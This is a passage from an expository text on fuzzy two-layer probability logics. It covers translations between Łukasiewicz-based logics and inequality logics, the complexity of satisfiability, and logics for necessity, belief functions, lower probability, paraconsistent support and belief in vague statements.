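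μ(φ) − 2μ(ψ) ≥ 0 ∨ μ(φ) ≥ 1.

The second half is the exception that arises because strong disjunction stops at 1, which is easy to overlook in the fuzzy formula.

The general method works in the same way. We can write the function of any Łukasiewicz formula as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, each cut off at 0 and 1. If the formula contains Δ, some of these functions instead jump from 0 to 1 as soon as a linear function becomes positive. A maximum is 1 when at least one of its members is 1, so it becomes a disjunction. A minimum is 1 when all of its members are 1, so it becomes a conjunction. Each function inside a minimum becomes a linear inequality, which is strict if the function jumps.

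Fagin and colleagues also defined a polynomial version of their logic, which allows probabilities to be multiplied. It can express the independence of two events as μ(φ ∧ ψ) = μ(φ)μ(ψ). To translate a polynomial inequality, we treat each product as a single variable, find the formula as before, and then replace each of these variables with the corresponding many-valued product. The equation for independence corresponds to Δ(P(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Pφ • Pψ)). This translation requires multiplication in the upper logic, but not the division that ŁΠ½ also provides.

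| Fuzzy probability logic | Connectives in the upper layer | Inequality logic | Translation of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP(Ł) | Łukasiewicz | linear | from fuzzy logic to inequalities only |
| FP(ŁΔ) | Łukasiewicz and Δ | linear | both ways |
| FP(PŁΔ) | Łukasiewicz, Δ and multiplication | polynomial | both ways |

FP(Ł) translates in one direction only because its continuous connectives cannot express strict inequalities, so the negation of an inequality has no counterpart.

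The translation was useful for the polynomial logic, which had lacked a simple set of axioms. Fagin and colleagues had axiomatised it only by using the general theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, and a later system needed a rule with infinitely many premises. FP(PŁΔ) has a short list of axioms and only finite proofs, so we can prove a polynomial statement by translating it into that logic. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) has since provided a direct alternative, a finite and complete list of axioms for comparing sums and products of probabilities.

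### Proofs without Δ

Baldi and colleagues considered the need for Δ inelegant and avoided it by changing the form of proofs. In their calculus, each line of a proof compares lists of formulas. Call the difference between 1 and a formula's value its shortfall. For two lists A and B, A ⪯ B means that the total shortfall of A is at least as great as that of B, and A ≺ B means that it is greater. We express that a single formula is fully true by putting the empty list to the left of ⪯ and the formula to the right.

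Let ⊥ be a sentence that always has the value 0, and so a shortfall of 1. Then:

- μ(p) + μ(q) ≥ 1 becomes ⊥ ⪯ Pp, Pq. The shortfalls on the right add up to 2 − μ(p) − μ(q), which is at most 1 exactly when the inequality holds.
- 10μ(p) ≥ 7 becomes a comparison with three copies of ⊥ on the left and ten copies of Pp on the right. The ten shortfalls add up to 10 − 10μ(p), which must be at most 3.
- The negation of 10μ(p) ≥ 7 has the ten copies of Pp on the left, the three copies of ⊥ on the right, and ≺ between them.

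The sign ≺ now expresses strictness, so the formulas don't need Δ. Logicians call such a comparison a sequent. A line of the proof may also be a hypersequent, which is a list of sequents of which at least one must hold. To test whether a conclusion follows from finitely many inequalities, we write "if all the assumptions hold, then so does the conclusion" as a conjunction of disjunctions. Each disjunction becomes a hypersequent, and the conclusion follows if and only if all these hypersequents hold in every model of FP(Ł).

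The calculus uses known rules for Łukasiewicz logic and an axiom that makes basic events either true or false. Another rule lets us put P in front of every formula in any proved sequent of event formulas. This rule is sound because the probability of an event is its average truth value over the worlds, weighted by μ, so a comparison that holds in every world also holds on average. For instance, the lists "φ ∨ ψ, φ ∧ ψ" and "φ, ψ" contain the same number of true formulas in every world. The rule then gives μ(φ ∨ ψ) + μ(φ ∧ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ), so additivity doesn't have to be an axiom.

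Baldi and colleagues proved that the calculus is complete for deriving a hypersequent from finitely many sequents. They also obtained a new completeness proof for the inequality logic by translating the calculus's proofs into it step by step. They consider this proof simpler than the earlier one, which was based on linear programming.

Their calculus has a drawback for proof search. One of its rules resembles reasoning by cases. If a conclusion follows both when A ⪯ B holds and when it fails, we may infer the conclusion outright. The lists A and B don't appear in the conclusion, so anyone working backwards from it has to guess them. In 2020 it was an open question whether the calculus has a version without such a rule. Baldi and colleagues also could not extend the method to the polynomial logic, because they knew of no suitable calculus for Łukasiewicz logic with multiplication.

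### What changes in translation

The value of a fuzzy formula can show how far a claim is from being true. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár call the statements of the inequality logic precise and those of the fuzzy logic imprecise. They read Pp → Pq as "the probability of p is not much higher than that of q", and Pp ↔ Pq as "the two probabilities do not differ much". If a forecaster says the chance of rain is at least 0.7, the inequality is equally false whether the probability is 0.69 or 0.05, but the fuzzy formula 0.7 → P(rain) has value 0.99 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Adding Δ turns the imprecise statement into the precise one, which has value 0 in both cases.

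We can also compare such comparisons with each other. Let p and q stand for rain in Prague on Monday and on Tuesday, and r and s for rain in Vienna on the same two days. Then Pp → Pq has a shortfall equal to the drop in the chance of rain in Prague, or 0 if there is no drop. The formula

(Pp → Pq) → (Pr → Ps)

is fully true exactly when the drop in Vienna is no larger than the drop in Prague. If the drop is 0.1 in Prague and 0.4 in Vienna, the two inner implications have the values 0.9 and 0.6, so the whole formula has the value 0.7. It is 0.3 short of full truth, which is the difference between the drops. The translation needs two cases, μ(s) ≥ μ(r) ∨ μ(r) − μ(s) ≤ μ(p) − μ(q), and it is either true or false.

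For most numerical claims, though, inequalities are easier to read. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, discuss the claim that rain is twice as likely as snow. As an equation, this is just μ(rain) = 2μ(snow). The obvious fuzzy version, Δ(P(rain) ↔ (P(snow) ⊕ P(snow))), is wrong, because it is also true when rain and snow are both certain. Using the cut-off subtraction ⊖, we can write Δ((P(rain) ⊖ P(snow)) ↔ P(snow)) instead. A mechanical translation may be longer still. For "at least twice as likely", a standard way of building the formula gives

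Δ¬(((P(snow) ⊖ P(rain)) ⊕ P(snow)) ⊙ (P(rain) → P(snow))),

although Δ(P(snow) → (P(rain) ⊖ P(snow))) would do.

Translating in the other direction can also make formulas very long. Suppose we join twenty formulas of the form (Pp ⊕ Pq) → Pr by weak conjunction, each with new events. Each formula is fully true in either of two cases, so writing the whole conjunction as a disjunction of conjunctions gives 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

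The fuzzy logics have shorter lists of axioms. For P, they need only three axioms and the rule of necessitation, while the inequality logic needs seven schemes for algebra alone. This comparison slightly favors the fuzzy logics because it leaves out the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, which are themselves rules for a kind of addition, and the axioms for Δ that FP(ŁΔ) also needs. But these axioms come from a logic already studied for other reasons, so existing results about it can be used directly.

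The short list of axioms is possible because the language has addition. Ibeling and colleagues proved that, without powerful additional rules of inference, no finite list of axiom schemes is complete for a weaker language that can compare the probabilities of two events but not add probabilities. Even without truth constants, FP(Ł) can express the sums it needs through strong disjunction.

The fuzzy approach also makes it easier to change the upper logic. Bílková and colleagues mention that one could replace Łukasiewicz logic with Gödel logic, another many-valued logic, to reason about which of two events is more certain rather than about numbers. Being able to change only the measure is less of an advantage, because the inequality approach allows this too. Halpern and Pucella kept its language of linear inequalities and replaced the axioms for probability with axioms for upper probability,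 the largest probability that a set of measures gives to an event.

### The cost of deciding what follows

A formula is satisfiable if some probability measure makes it true, or fully true in the fuzzy case. Fagin and colleagues proved that satisfiability in the linear inequality logic is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every positive answer has a short certificate that we can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Satisfiability in propositional logic is also NP-complete, so by this measure it is no harder to decide in the linear inequality logic.

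This is surprising at first, because a certificate has to describe a probability measure. With 50 basic sentences there are 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, more than 10¹⁵, and listing a weight for each would take far too long. The proof, which Ibeling and colleagues retell, shows that we never need so many:

1. Replace the probability of each event by the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. The formula becomes a choice between systems of linear inequalities, with the weights as unknowns.
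2. Each system has many unknowns but few inequalities, at most about as many as the formula has symbols.
3. If a system of m linear inequalities has a solution without negative numbers, it has one in which at most m unknowns are not 0. These can be fractions with fairly few digits.

A satisfiable formula with 200 symbols has a model in which at most about 200 worlds have positive weight, and we can use these worlds and their weights as a certificate of satisfiability. The problem is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because an event formula φ is satisfiable in propositional logic exactly when μ(φ) > 0 is satisfiable.

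Hájek and Tulipani proved in 2001 that satisfiability in FP(Ł) is also NP-complete. This doesn't follow from the translation alone, since the translated formula may be exponentially longer, but a similar argument works directly on the original formula. For each implication, the certificate records whether the antecedent's value x is at most the consequent's value y. If it is, the implication has value 1, and otherwise 1 − x + y. This turns the formula into a system of linear inequalities. If the system has a solution, it again has one with few positive weights.

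Later work extended this result to other measures. Bílková and colleagues used Hájek and Tulipani's technique to show that validity, or truth in every model, is coNP-complete in four logics of probability and belief functions, all of which allow contradictory information. CoNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions about all models. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár report that satisfiability is also NP-complete in a fuzzy logic of upper probability and in one of conditional probability, but harder in their own logic, which has operators for knowledge and action.

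Multiplication makes a greater difference. Early results placed satisfiability for both the polynomial inequality logic and FP(PŁΔ) in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps not in a reasonable time. *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024) reports that Mossé, Ibeling and Icard later showed satisfiability for the polynomial logic to be complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in the real numbers. This class lies between NP and PSPACE, and researchers conjecture that it is harder than NP.

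Multiplication can force a probability to be irrational, which is one obstacle to a short certificate. Suppose that p and q occur together with probability 0.5, and that p given q is exactly as probable as q. Then 0.5/μ(q) = μ(q), so μ(q) is 1/√2, which we cannot write as a fraction. Ibeling and colleagues found that satisfiability is ∃ℝ-complete even for a language that can state only that two events are equally probable or that they are independent, and combine such statements with classical connectives. Both kinds of statement have short translations into FP(PŁΔ), so satisfiability in that logic is at least as hard.

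### Equivalent formulas with different degrees

The translation theorems concern full truth. The formulas Pp and Pp ⊙ Pp are each fully true exactly when p is certain, so each follows from the other, and both translate into μ(p) ≥ 1. But if p has probability 0.7, the first formula has the value 0.7 and the second has the value 0.4. Translating the formulas themselves loses this difference.

We can still describe the difference in the inequality logic, one threshold at a time. Pp is at least 0.7 true exactly when μ(p) ≥ 0.7, and Pp ⊙ Pp is at least 0.4 true exactly when 2μ(p) − 1 ≥ 0.4, which is the same condition. But the inequality logic has no single formula whose truth value varies with the probability.

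With Δ in the fuzzy language, fuzzy formulas and linear inequalities can express the same restrictions on a probability measure, and the same conclusions follow from corresponding restrictions. The same holds for polynomial inequalities once we add multiplication. Whether this makes the fuzzy version redundant depends on whether the intermediate degrees are useful in an account of belief, and the theorems don't settle that.

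## Replacing probability with possibility, belief functions or lower probabilities

Axiom FP3 makes the degrees of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, which is awkward for an agent with little evidence. If Anna has heard nothing about a town's water, she has no reason to believe that it is safe and no reason to believe that it isn't, but under FP3 she can't give both sentences a low degree. Philosophers disagree about whether she should have a single probability anyway, but the two-layer language doesn't require one. We can keep the Łukasiewicz connectives and most of the completeness proof, and change the operator's axioms so that its value is some other measure.

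### Necessity and possibility

Hájek and colleagues gave the first example in 1995, alongside the logic of "probably". Write Nφ for "φ is certain". The axioms are:

- FPS1: Nφ, whenever φ is an axiom of classical propositional logic;
- FPS2: N(φ → ψ) → (Nφ → Nψ);
- FPS3: ¬N⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction;
- FPS4: (Nφ ∧ Nψ) ↔ N(φ ∧ ψ).

The first two axioms are FP1 and FP2 with a new letter. FPS3 is weaker than FP3, since it requires only that a contradiction have degree 0. FPS4 replaces additivity and makes a conjunction exactly as certain as its less certain conjunct.

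The measures that satisfy these axioms are the necessity measures, which are defined from degrees of possibility. Suppose Anna has lost her keys. She finds it fully possible that they are in the hall, possible to degree 0.4 that they are in the kitchen, and possible to degree 0.1 that they are in the car. The possibility of a sentence is the highest possibility of any world where it is true, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. So "they are in the hall" has necessity 0.6, because the most possible alternative, the kitchen, has possibility 0.4. "They are in the hall or the kitchen" has necessity 0.9, and "they are in the kitchen" has necessity 0.

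If Anna had no idea where the keys were, every place would be fully possible. A necessity measure would represent her ignorance by assigning 0 to each sentence like "they are in the hall" and to its negation. It cannot represent mixed evidence, because φ ∧ ¬φ is a contradiction and so, by FPS4 and FPS3, at least one of Nφ and N¬φ must be 0. An agent who is somewhat certain of a sentence therefore can't be at all certain of its negation.

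Necessity is truth-functional for "and" but, like all-or-nothing belief, not for "or". Necessity measures therefore avoid the collapse to 0 and 1, which requires truth-functionality for both connectives.

The main theorem has the same form as for probability: an evaluation satisfies FPS1 to FPS4 if and only if the values of the atoms form a necessity measure. Only FPS2 takes some work to verify. If φ is no more certain than ψ, then Nφ → Nψ is fully true and FPS2 holds. Suppose instead that φ is more certain than ψ. Since ψ is equivalent to (ψ ∨ φ) ∧ (ψ ∨ ¬φ), its necessity is the smaller of the necessities of these two disjunctions. The first is at least as certain as φ, and therefore more certain than ψ, so the smaller value must be that of ψ ∨ ¬φ, which is φ → ψ. Hence φ → ψ has the same necessity as ψ, and FPS2 holds because Nφ → Nψ is never less true than Nψ.

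Completeness follows as before. In any theory that contains the four axioms, the provability degree of a formula is the greatest lower bound of its values over all necessity measures that satisfy the theory.

A separate possibility operator is unnecessary, because "φ is possible" can be written as ¬N¬φ. Hájek and colleagues warn that FPS2 fails for possibility. If Anna knows nothing about the weather, "rain" and "no rain" are both fully possible. Since rain → ⊥ is equivalent to "no rain", it is also fully possible, and FPS2 would then make the contradiction ⊥ fully possible.

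### One inference under two measures

A visitor is coming to dinner. We are sure to degree 0.8 that he is coming by train or by car (φ ∨ ψ), and to degree 0.6 that if he comes by train, he will arrive before seven (¬φ ∨ χ). These premises entail that he is coming by car or will arrive before seven (ψ ∨ χ).

Under necessity, the conclusion has a degree of at least 0.6, because by FPS4 the conjunction of the premises is as certain as the weaker premise, and the conclusion is at least as certain as the conjunction. This is the basic inference rule of possibilistic logic, an older system that attaches necessity degrees to classical formulas. Hájek and colleagues derive the rule from their axioms, but admit that possibilistic logic doesn't need a full many-valued logic.

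Under probability, the premises guarantee only 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The following measure attains this bound:

| How and when he comes | Weight | φ ∨ ψ | ¬φ ∨ χ | ψ ∨ χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By car, after seven | 0.4 | true | true | true |
| By train, after seven | 0.4 | true | false | false |
| On foot, after seven | 0.2 | false | true | false |

The exceptions to the first premise have weight 0.2 and those to the second have weight 0.4. If these weights are probabilities, the weights of separate exceptions add up, so the conclusion may fail with probability 0.6. If they are possibilities, the possibility that at least one exception occurs is the larger of the two weights, 0.4.

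The gap becomes very large with many premises. From a hundred premises, each with necessity 0.99, we can infer their conjunction with necessity 0.99. If each has probability 0.99 instead, their conjunction has a probability of about 0.37 when they are independent, and it may be 0 when they are not. But necessity is sometimes the wrong choice, as a lottery shows. Suppose we know that exactly one of a hundred tickets wins. Then "every ticket loses" has necessity 0, so by FPS4 "this ticket loses" has necessity 0 for at least one ticket, and for every ticket if we treat them all alike. A necessity measure therefore can't express that each ticket will very probably lose. It suits ranked evidence, such as reports from sources that differ in trustworthiness, where we care about the weakest piece of evidence and have no frequencies to add up.

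### Belief as the probability of knowing

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Anna draws one without looking. Her evidence supports "red" to degree 1/3 and "not red" to degree 2/3. A necessity measure can't assign positive degrees to both. A probability measure can, but it also has to divide the 2/3 between black and yellow, and Anna has no evidence for any particular division.

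Dempster–Shafer theory does not divide the 2/3 between black and yellow. It assigns weights, called masses, to sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Here {red} has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3. The degree of belief in a sentence is the total mass of the sets where it is true in every world. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation, is the total mass of the sets where it is true in at least one world.

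| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |

A belief of 0 in "black" means that no evidence establishes it, not that the evidence counts against it. "Black" still has plausibility 2/3, whereas a sentence that the evidence rules out has plausibility 0.

Belief functions need not be additive, as the urn shows, but they do obey a law. For two sentences,

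bel(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ bel(φ) + bel(ψ) − bel(φ ∧ ψ).

Similar inequalities apply to three sentences, four sentences, and so on, and a general definition of belief functions must include all of them. Hájek and colleagues expected that translating these inequalities directly would produce very cumbersome axioms, so in 1995 they left belief functions as an open problem and suggested adding modal operators.

Godo, Hájek and Esteva (2003) define the degree of belief in φ as the truth value of P□φ, "it is probable that φ is known", where □φ means that φ is known. Even when φ is uncertain, □φ is a crisp sentence, because one either knows φ or doesn't, so we can ask how probable it is. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, trace the idea to Enrique Ruspini's work from 1986. Judea Pearl later described belief as the probability that the evidence proves a sentence, and in 1988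 Philippe Smets wrote it as P(□φ).

In the urn example, suppose someone will tell Anna only whether the ball is red. Then P□φ is the probability that she will know φ. If the ball is black or yellow, she will learn only that it is one of the two. So she will never know that it is black, and P□(black) is 0. She will know that it is black or yellow whenever it isn't red, so P□(black ∨ yellow) is 2/3.

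The logic needs no new axioms for P. The lower layer becomes the modal logic S5, which adds four axioms to classical logic:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- □φ → φ, so that only truths are known;
- □φ → □□φ;
- φ → □◇φ, where ◇ is short for ¬□¬.

A rule also makes every theorem known. The operator P obeys the axioms of FP(Ł), but applies to formulas that may contain □. Godo and colleagues used ŁΠ½ for the upper layer. *A Modal Logic for Uncertainty* (Corsi, Flaminio and colleagues, 2023) uses plain Łukasiewicz logic there instead and states the completeness theorem as follows. A finite set T of formulas built from atoms P□φ proves another such formula if and only if that formula is fully true under every belief function that makes every formula in T fully true.

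The inequalities for belief functions now follow from additivity. Anyone who knows φ or knows ψ also knows φ ∨ ψ, so P□(φ ∨ ψ) is at least P(□φ ∨ □ψ). Since P is additive, P(□φ ∨ □ψ) equals P□φ + P□ψ − P(□φ ∧ □ψ). Knowing both φ and ψ is the same as knowing φ ∧ ψ, so P□(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ P□φ + P□ψ − P□(φ ∧ ψ). The same steps work for any number of sentences. The difference between the two sides is the probability that Anna knows the disjunction without knowing either disjunct. In the urn example, this is the whole 2/3.

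Probabilities and necessity measures are special cases of belief functions. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni recall in *Logics for belief functions on MV-algebras* that a belief function is a probability if only single worlds have mass, and a necessity measure if the sets with mass are nested, each inside the next. The sets are nested in the example of Anna's lost keys, where the hall alone has mass 0.6, the hall and the kitchen together have 0.3, and all three places together have 0.1. Adding masses gives the same degrees as before, 0.6 for the hall and 0.9 for "the hall or the kitchen".

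### A belief logic without accessibility

In S5, a model of the urn requires three worlds, with the black and yellow worlds accessible from each other. The measure must then give each of these two worlds its own weight, such as 1/2 and 1/6, although no degree of belief depends on how the weight is split between them. S5 also contains formulas that have no role in a belief function, such as □□φ or rain ∧ □snow.

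Dubois and colleagues simplify the lower layer, which contains only sentences of the form □φ, where φ has no modal operators, and classical combinations of these. A model is a non-empty set E of worlds that an agent considers possible, and □φ is true in E if φ is true in every world of E. The model has no accessibility relation and no actual world. Three axioms beyond classical logic suffice: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), □φ for every tautology φ, and □φ → ¬□¬φ. The last replaces the S5 axiom □φ → φ, because without an actual world we can require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not true.

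P now measures sets of these models, so the weights go to sets of worlds, as in a mass assignment. The urn example requires only the two masses we started with. Dubois and colleagues prove that every belief function arises in this way from a probability on the modal sentences, and that the logic is complete for finite theories, with or without truth constants. The completeness proof is the same as for FP(Ł), and it works because finitely many basic sentences still generate only finitely many modal sentences up to equivalence.

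As with probability, we can derive P□ψ at degree r + s − 1, or 0 if that is negative, from P□φ at degree r and P□(φ → ψ) at degree s. The dinner guest's 0.4 therefore holds for belief functions too. Adding FPS4 for the combined operator P□ raises the degree to the smaller of r and s, as with necessity.

Adding the same incompatible alternative to two events does not change which is more probable, but it can change which is more strongly believed. In the urn, Anna believes "red" to degree 1/3 and "black" to degree 0. If we add "yellow" to both, she believes "red or yellow" to degree 1/3 and "black or yellow" to degree 2/3, so the order is reversed. Thus P□(black) → P□(red) is fully true, but P□(black ∨ yellow) → P□(red ∨ yellow) has the value 2/3. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only for nested events. If ψ implies φ and Anna believes φ more strongly than ψ, she still believes it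 more strongly after we add to both an alternative that is incompatible with φ.

Dubois and colleagues name one major omission, Dempster's rule for pooling independent pieces of evidence. Suppose two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.8, both report that the ball is red, and an unreliable witness's report is no evidence either way. Ignoring what we know about the urn, we should believe "red" to degree 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, the probability that at least one witness is reliable. The rule multiplies masses, and Łukasiewicz logic has no multiplication. The 2003 logic does have multiplication and was a first step towards formalizing the rule, but doing the same over the simpler lower layer was still an open problem in 2023.

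### Lower probability

We can also describe what Anna knows about the urn with a set of ordinary probability measures, one for each possible mixture of black and yellow balls. All of them give "red" probability 1/3, but the probability of "black" ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability of a sentence is the smallest probability that any of these measures gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. "Black" and "yellow" each have lower probability 0, while "black or yellow" has lower probability 2/3.

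These are the same numbers as before, obtained with the operators in the opposite order. The value of P□φ is the probability, under a single measure, that φ is known. In □Pφ, each world has its own measure, and the formula's value is the lowest value of Pφ in any accessible world. The □ in □Pφ is Hájek's many-valued operator, while the □ in P□φ is two-valued.

The order of P and □ matters even for a fair coin. Suppose that Anna considers heads and tails possible and that the measure in both worlds gives each side 1/2. She can't know that the coin landed heads, so P□(heads) is 0. But heads has probability 1/2 in every accessible world, so □P(heads) is 1/2. Corsi and colleagues point out that with other measures □Pφ can be the smaller of the two, since the accessible worlds may have measures quite unlike the one used to calculate P□φ. Their language contains both orders, so a single formula,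 □Pφ → P□φ, can express that the lower probability of φ is no greater than the belief in it.

In Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's logic, the accessible worlds can represent the states an action may lead to, instead of what an agent doesn't know.

Every belief function is a lower probability: its value for each event is the lowest that any probability measure assigns to that event, among the measures that are nowhere below the belief function. But not every lower probability is a belief function. For example, suppose that two coins lie under a cloth. Someone tossed the first, a fair coin, and then laid the second beside it, either with the same side up or with the opposite side up. Anna doesn't know which of these two procedures the person followed.

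| | Both heads | Only the first heads | Only the second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side up | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Opposite side up | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

"The first is heads" and "the second is heads" each have probability 1/2 under both procedures, so their lower probabilities are also 1/2. The lower probability of "both are heads" is 0, given by the second row, and that of "at least one is heads" is 1/2, given by the first. A belief function with the same values for the first three sentences would have to give the last one at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

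This is because half of the evidence would have to establish that the first coin is heads and the other half that the second is, with no overlap, since nothing establishes both. All of the evidence would then establish that at least one coin is heads, although both may be tails. Anna does not know how the coins are connected, and no distribution of masses can express that ignorance. The same failure occurs with less extreme measures. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, a set of four measures on four worlds gives a lower probability of 5/8 to an event for which a belief function would need at least 3/4.

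### Completeness for lower probability

The logic of Corsi and colleagues combines systems introduced earlier. □ obeys S5 inside P and Hájek's many-valued version of S5 outside P, while P obeys the axioms of FP(Ł). Typical axioms of the many-valued version are □Φ → Φ and □(Ψ → Φ) → (Ψ → □Φ), where Ψ must be built from formulas that begin with □, so that it has the same value in every accessible world.

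The new result concerns formulas built with Łukasiewicz connectives from atoms □Pφ, where φ contains no modal operator. A finite set T of such formulas proves another such formula if and only if that formula is fully true under every lower probability that makes all of T fully true.

The proof has to connect lower probabilities with models in which each world has a measure. Take a lower probability on finitely many worlds. For every event, there is a probability measure that equals the lower probability on that event and is nowhere below it on the others. We build a model with one such measure for each event, so that the lowest value of Pφ in the model is the lower probability of φ. Then, as usual, we replace each atom Pφ by a variable, note that finitely many axioms are enough, and appeal to the completeness of the many-valued S5. *Strong standard completeness theorems for S5-modal Łukasiewicz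 logics* (Castaño, Díaz Varela and Savoy, 2024) proves that completeness result and extends it to infinite theories by adding an infinitary rule.

This part of the logic is decidable because any formula that doesn't follow fails in some finite model. Corsi and colleagues had no completeness theorem for the full language, in which the two orders mix. They also did not know how to single out the measures that are more general than belief functions but less general than lower probabilities. These measures satisfy the inequalities for up to n sentences but not for more.

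One can also start with □P and narrow it down by adding axioms. The axiom that □P is additive leaves only models in which the accessible worlds agree on all probabilities, and FPS4 for □P leaves only the necessity measures. To get belief functions, we must add an axiom for each of the infinitely many inequalities, and these axioms are not needed with P□.

### Two-valued logics for the same measures

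None of these measures requires a many-valued logic. Fagin and colleagues had already extended their inequality logic to belief functions. The logic in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* covers both upper and lower probabilities, because the lower probability of φ is 1 minus the upper probability of ¬φ.

Axioms for upper probabilities are hard to find. Halpern and Pucella show that several natural inequalities about pairs and unions of events, even taken together, don't characterise upper probabilities. A condition about covering does. If every world belongs to at least k of the events A₁ to Aₘ, and every world in A belongs to at least k + n of them, then the upper probabilities of A₁ to Aₘ must add up to at least k plus n times that of A. In the urn example, each colour belongs to two of the three events "red or black", "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so their upper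 probabilities must add up to at least 2. They are 1, 1 and 2/3, which add up to 8/3.

The axiom that expresses this condition has infinitely many instances, of growing length. Halpern and Pucella proved that finitely many instances are enough for any finite number of worlds, but their proof gives no bound on how many. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is still only NP-complete, because any satisfiable formula can be satisfied with a few measures on a few worlds.

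The fuzzy logics avoid such lists mostly because they contain □, which an inequality logic could also contain. If an inequality logic had terms like μ(□φ), its ordinary axioms for probability would yield belief functions. For lower probability, □(μ(φ) ≥ 0.5) would mean, in two-valued terms, that φ has a probability of at least 0.5 in every accessible world. The many-valued □ adds a single formula, □Pφ, whose value is the highest threshold for which such a statement is true.

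Gallardo and Viglizzo (2024) also treat several of these measures together, but outside the two-layer approach, in *Coalgebraic Modal Logic for Dynamic Systems with Uncertainty*. They give axioms and a completeness theorem for systems that change over time, where upper and lower probabilities, belief functions or possibility measures may describe the uncertainty.

### Contradictory evidence

All the measures so far give a contradiction degree 0. Dempster–Shafer theory allows for conflict between sources, but Bílková and colleagues point out that a single source may contradict itself, as a witness in court sometimes does, or may give no information about an event, as can happen with a newspaper article. They therefore change the lower layer and describe events in Belnap–Dunn logic, where a source may support a sentence, its negation, both or neither. A source can then support a contradiction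 without supporting every other sentence, and it may fail to support φ ∨ ¬φ.

Each sentence now has a degree of support, and its negation has a separate one. The two may add up to less than 1 if information is missing, as with belief functions, but they may also add up to more than 1. *Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* gives an example with two states. An information source reports that p is both true and false in the state with weight 2/3, and only that p is false in the state with weight 1/3. So p has support 2/3 and its negation has support 1.

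The same information can be divided into four degrees that always add up to 1:

- pure belief in p, 0;
- pure disbelief, 1/3;
- conflict, 2/3;
- uncertainty, where the source is silent, 0.

One logic has an operator for support, and another has an operator for each of the four degrees. Each can be translated into the other. For instance, conflict about p is the support for p ∧ ¬p, and pure belief in p is the support for p minus the conflict.

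This distinguishes two situations that a single probability of 0.5 would represent identically. An agent may have no information about p, so uncertainty is 1, or only contradictory information, so conflict is 1. In both cases, she has no pure belief in p or in its negation.

Even here, the degrees in the lower layer are not truth-functional. In 2010 J. Michael Dunn proposed probabilities for this logic in which the degrees of two sentences determine the degree of their conjunction. Bílková and colleagues chose a version without that property because they hold that belief isn't compositional. Hájek puts the operator P in front of events for the same reason.

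Belief functions can also be defined over Belnap–Dunn logic, where the support for a negation ¬φ can mean either the belief in ¬φ, which is the mass of the evidence that establishes it, or the plausibility of ¬φ, which is the mass of the evidence compatible with it. Bílková and colleagues give a logic for each reading. These logics also have two-valued counterparts. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) sets up logics of linear inequalities alongside the many-valued ones and uses the connective Δ to translate between them.

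## Belief in vague statements

In FP(Ł), the value of P(rain) is the measure of the set of worlds where it is raining. "It is warm" doesn't pick out such a set, because it can be 0.6 true in a world. Suppose Anna hasn't been outside today and thinks that three temperatures are possible:

| Temperature | Probability | Degree to which it is warm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 18 °C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
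| 24 °C | 0.2 | 1 |

How strongly should she believe that it is warm? There are at least three candidates:

- the lowest degree of truth in any of the worlds, 0.2;
- the average degree of truth, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48;
- the probability that it is warm to at least degree 0.6, which is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

"It is warm to at least degree 0.6" is a crisp sentence, so FP(Ł) already covers the last candidate. But that candidate's value depends on an arbitrary threshold. The value is 1 with a threshold of 0.2, but 0.2 with a threshold of 1. The lowest value and the average need no threshold, and each has its own logic.

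### The lowest degree of truth

In *On the relationship between fuzzy autoepistemic logic and fuzzy modal logics*, Blondeel, Flaminio and colleagues (2015) interpret an operator B, "the agent believes that", like Hájek's many-valued □, except that some worlds may be inaccessible from others. The value of Bφ in a world is the lowest value that φ takes in any world accessible from that world. Since Bφ has a value in every world, just as φ does, the language needs only one layer. We can write BB(warm) and warm → B(warm), which have no counterparts in FP(Ł).

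The truth values come from a finite scale, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each has a truth constant. On a finite scale, Łukasiewicz logic is complete even for infinite sets of assumptions, and we can define Δφ as the strong conjunction of enough copies of φ. Five copies are enough on the scale above, because if the value of φ is below 1, each copy falls short of 1 by at least 0.2, and together the five shortfalls bring the value of the conjunction down to 0.

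Besides the axioms of the many-valued logic and a rule that makes the agent believe every theorem, the basic system has four axioms:

- B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ);
- (Bφ ∧ Bψ) → B(φ ∧ ψ);
- (Bφ ⊕ Bφ) ↔ B(φ ⊕ φ);
- B(c → φ) ↔ (c → Bφ), for every truth constant c.

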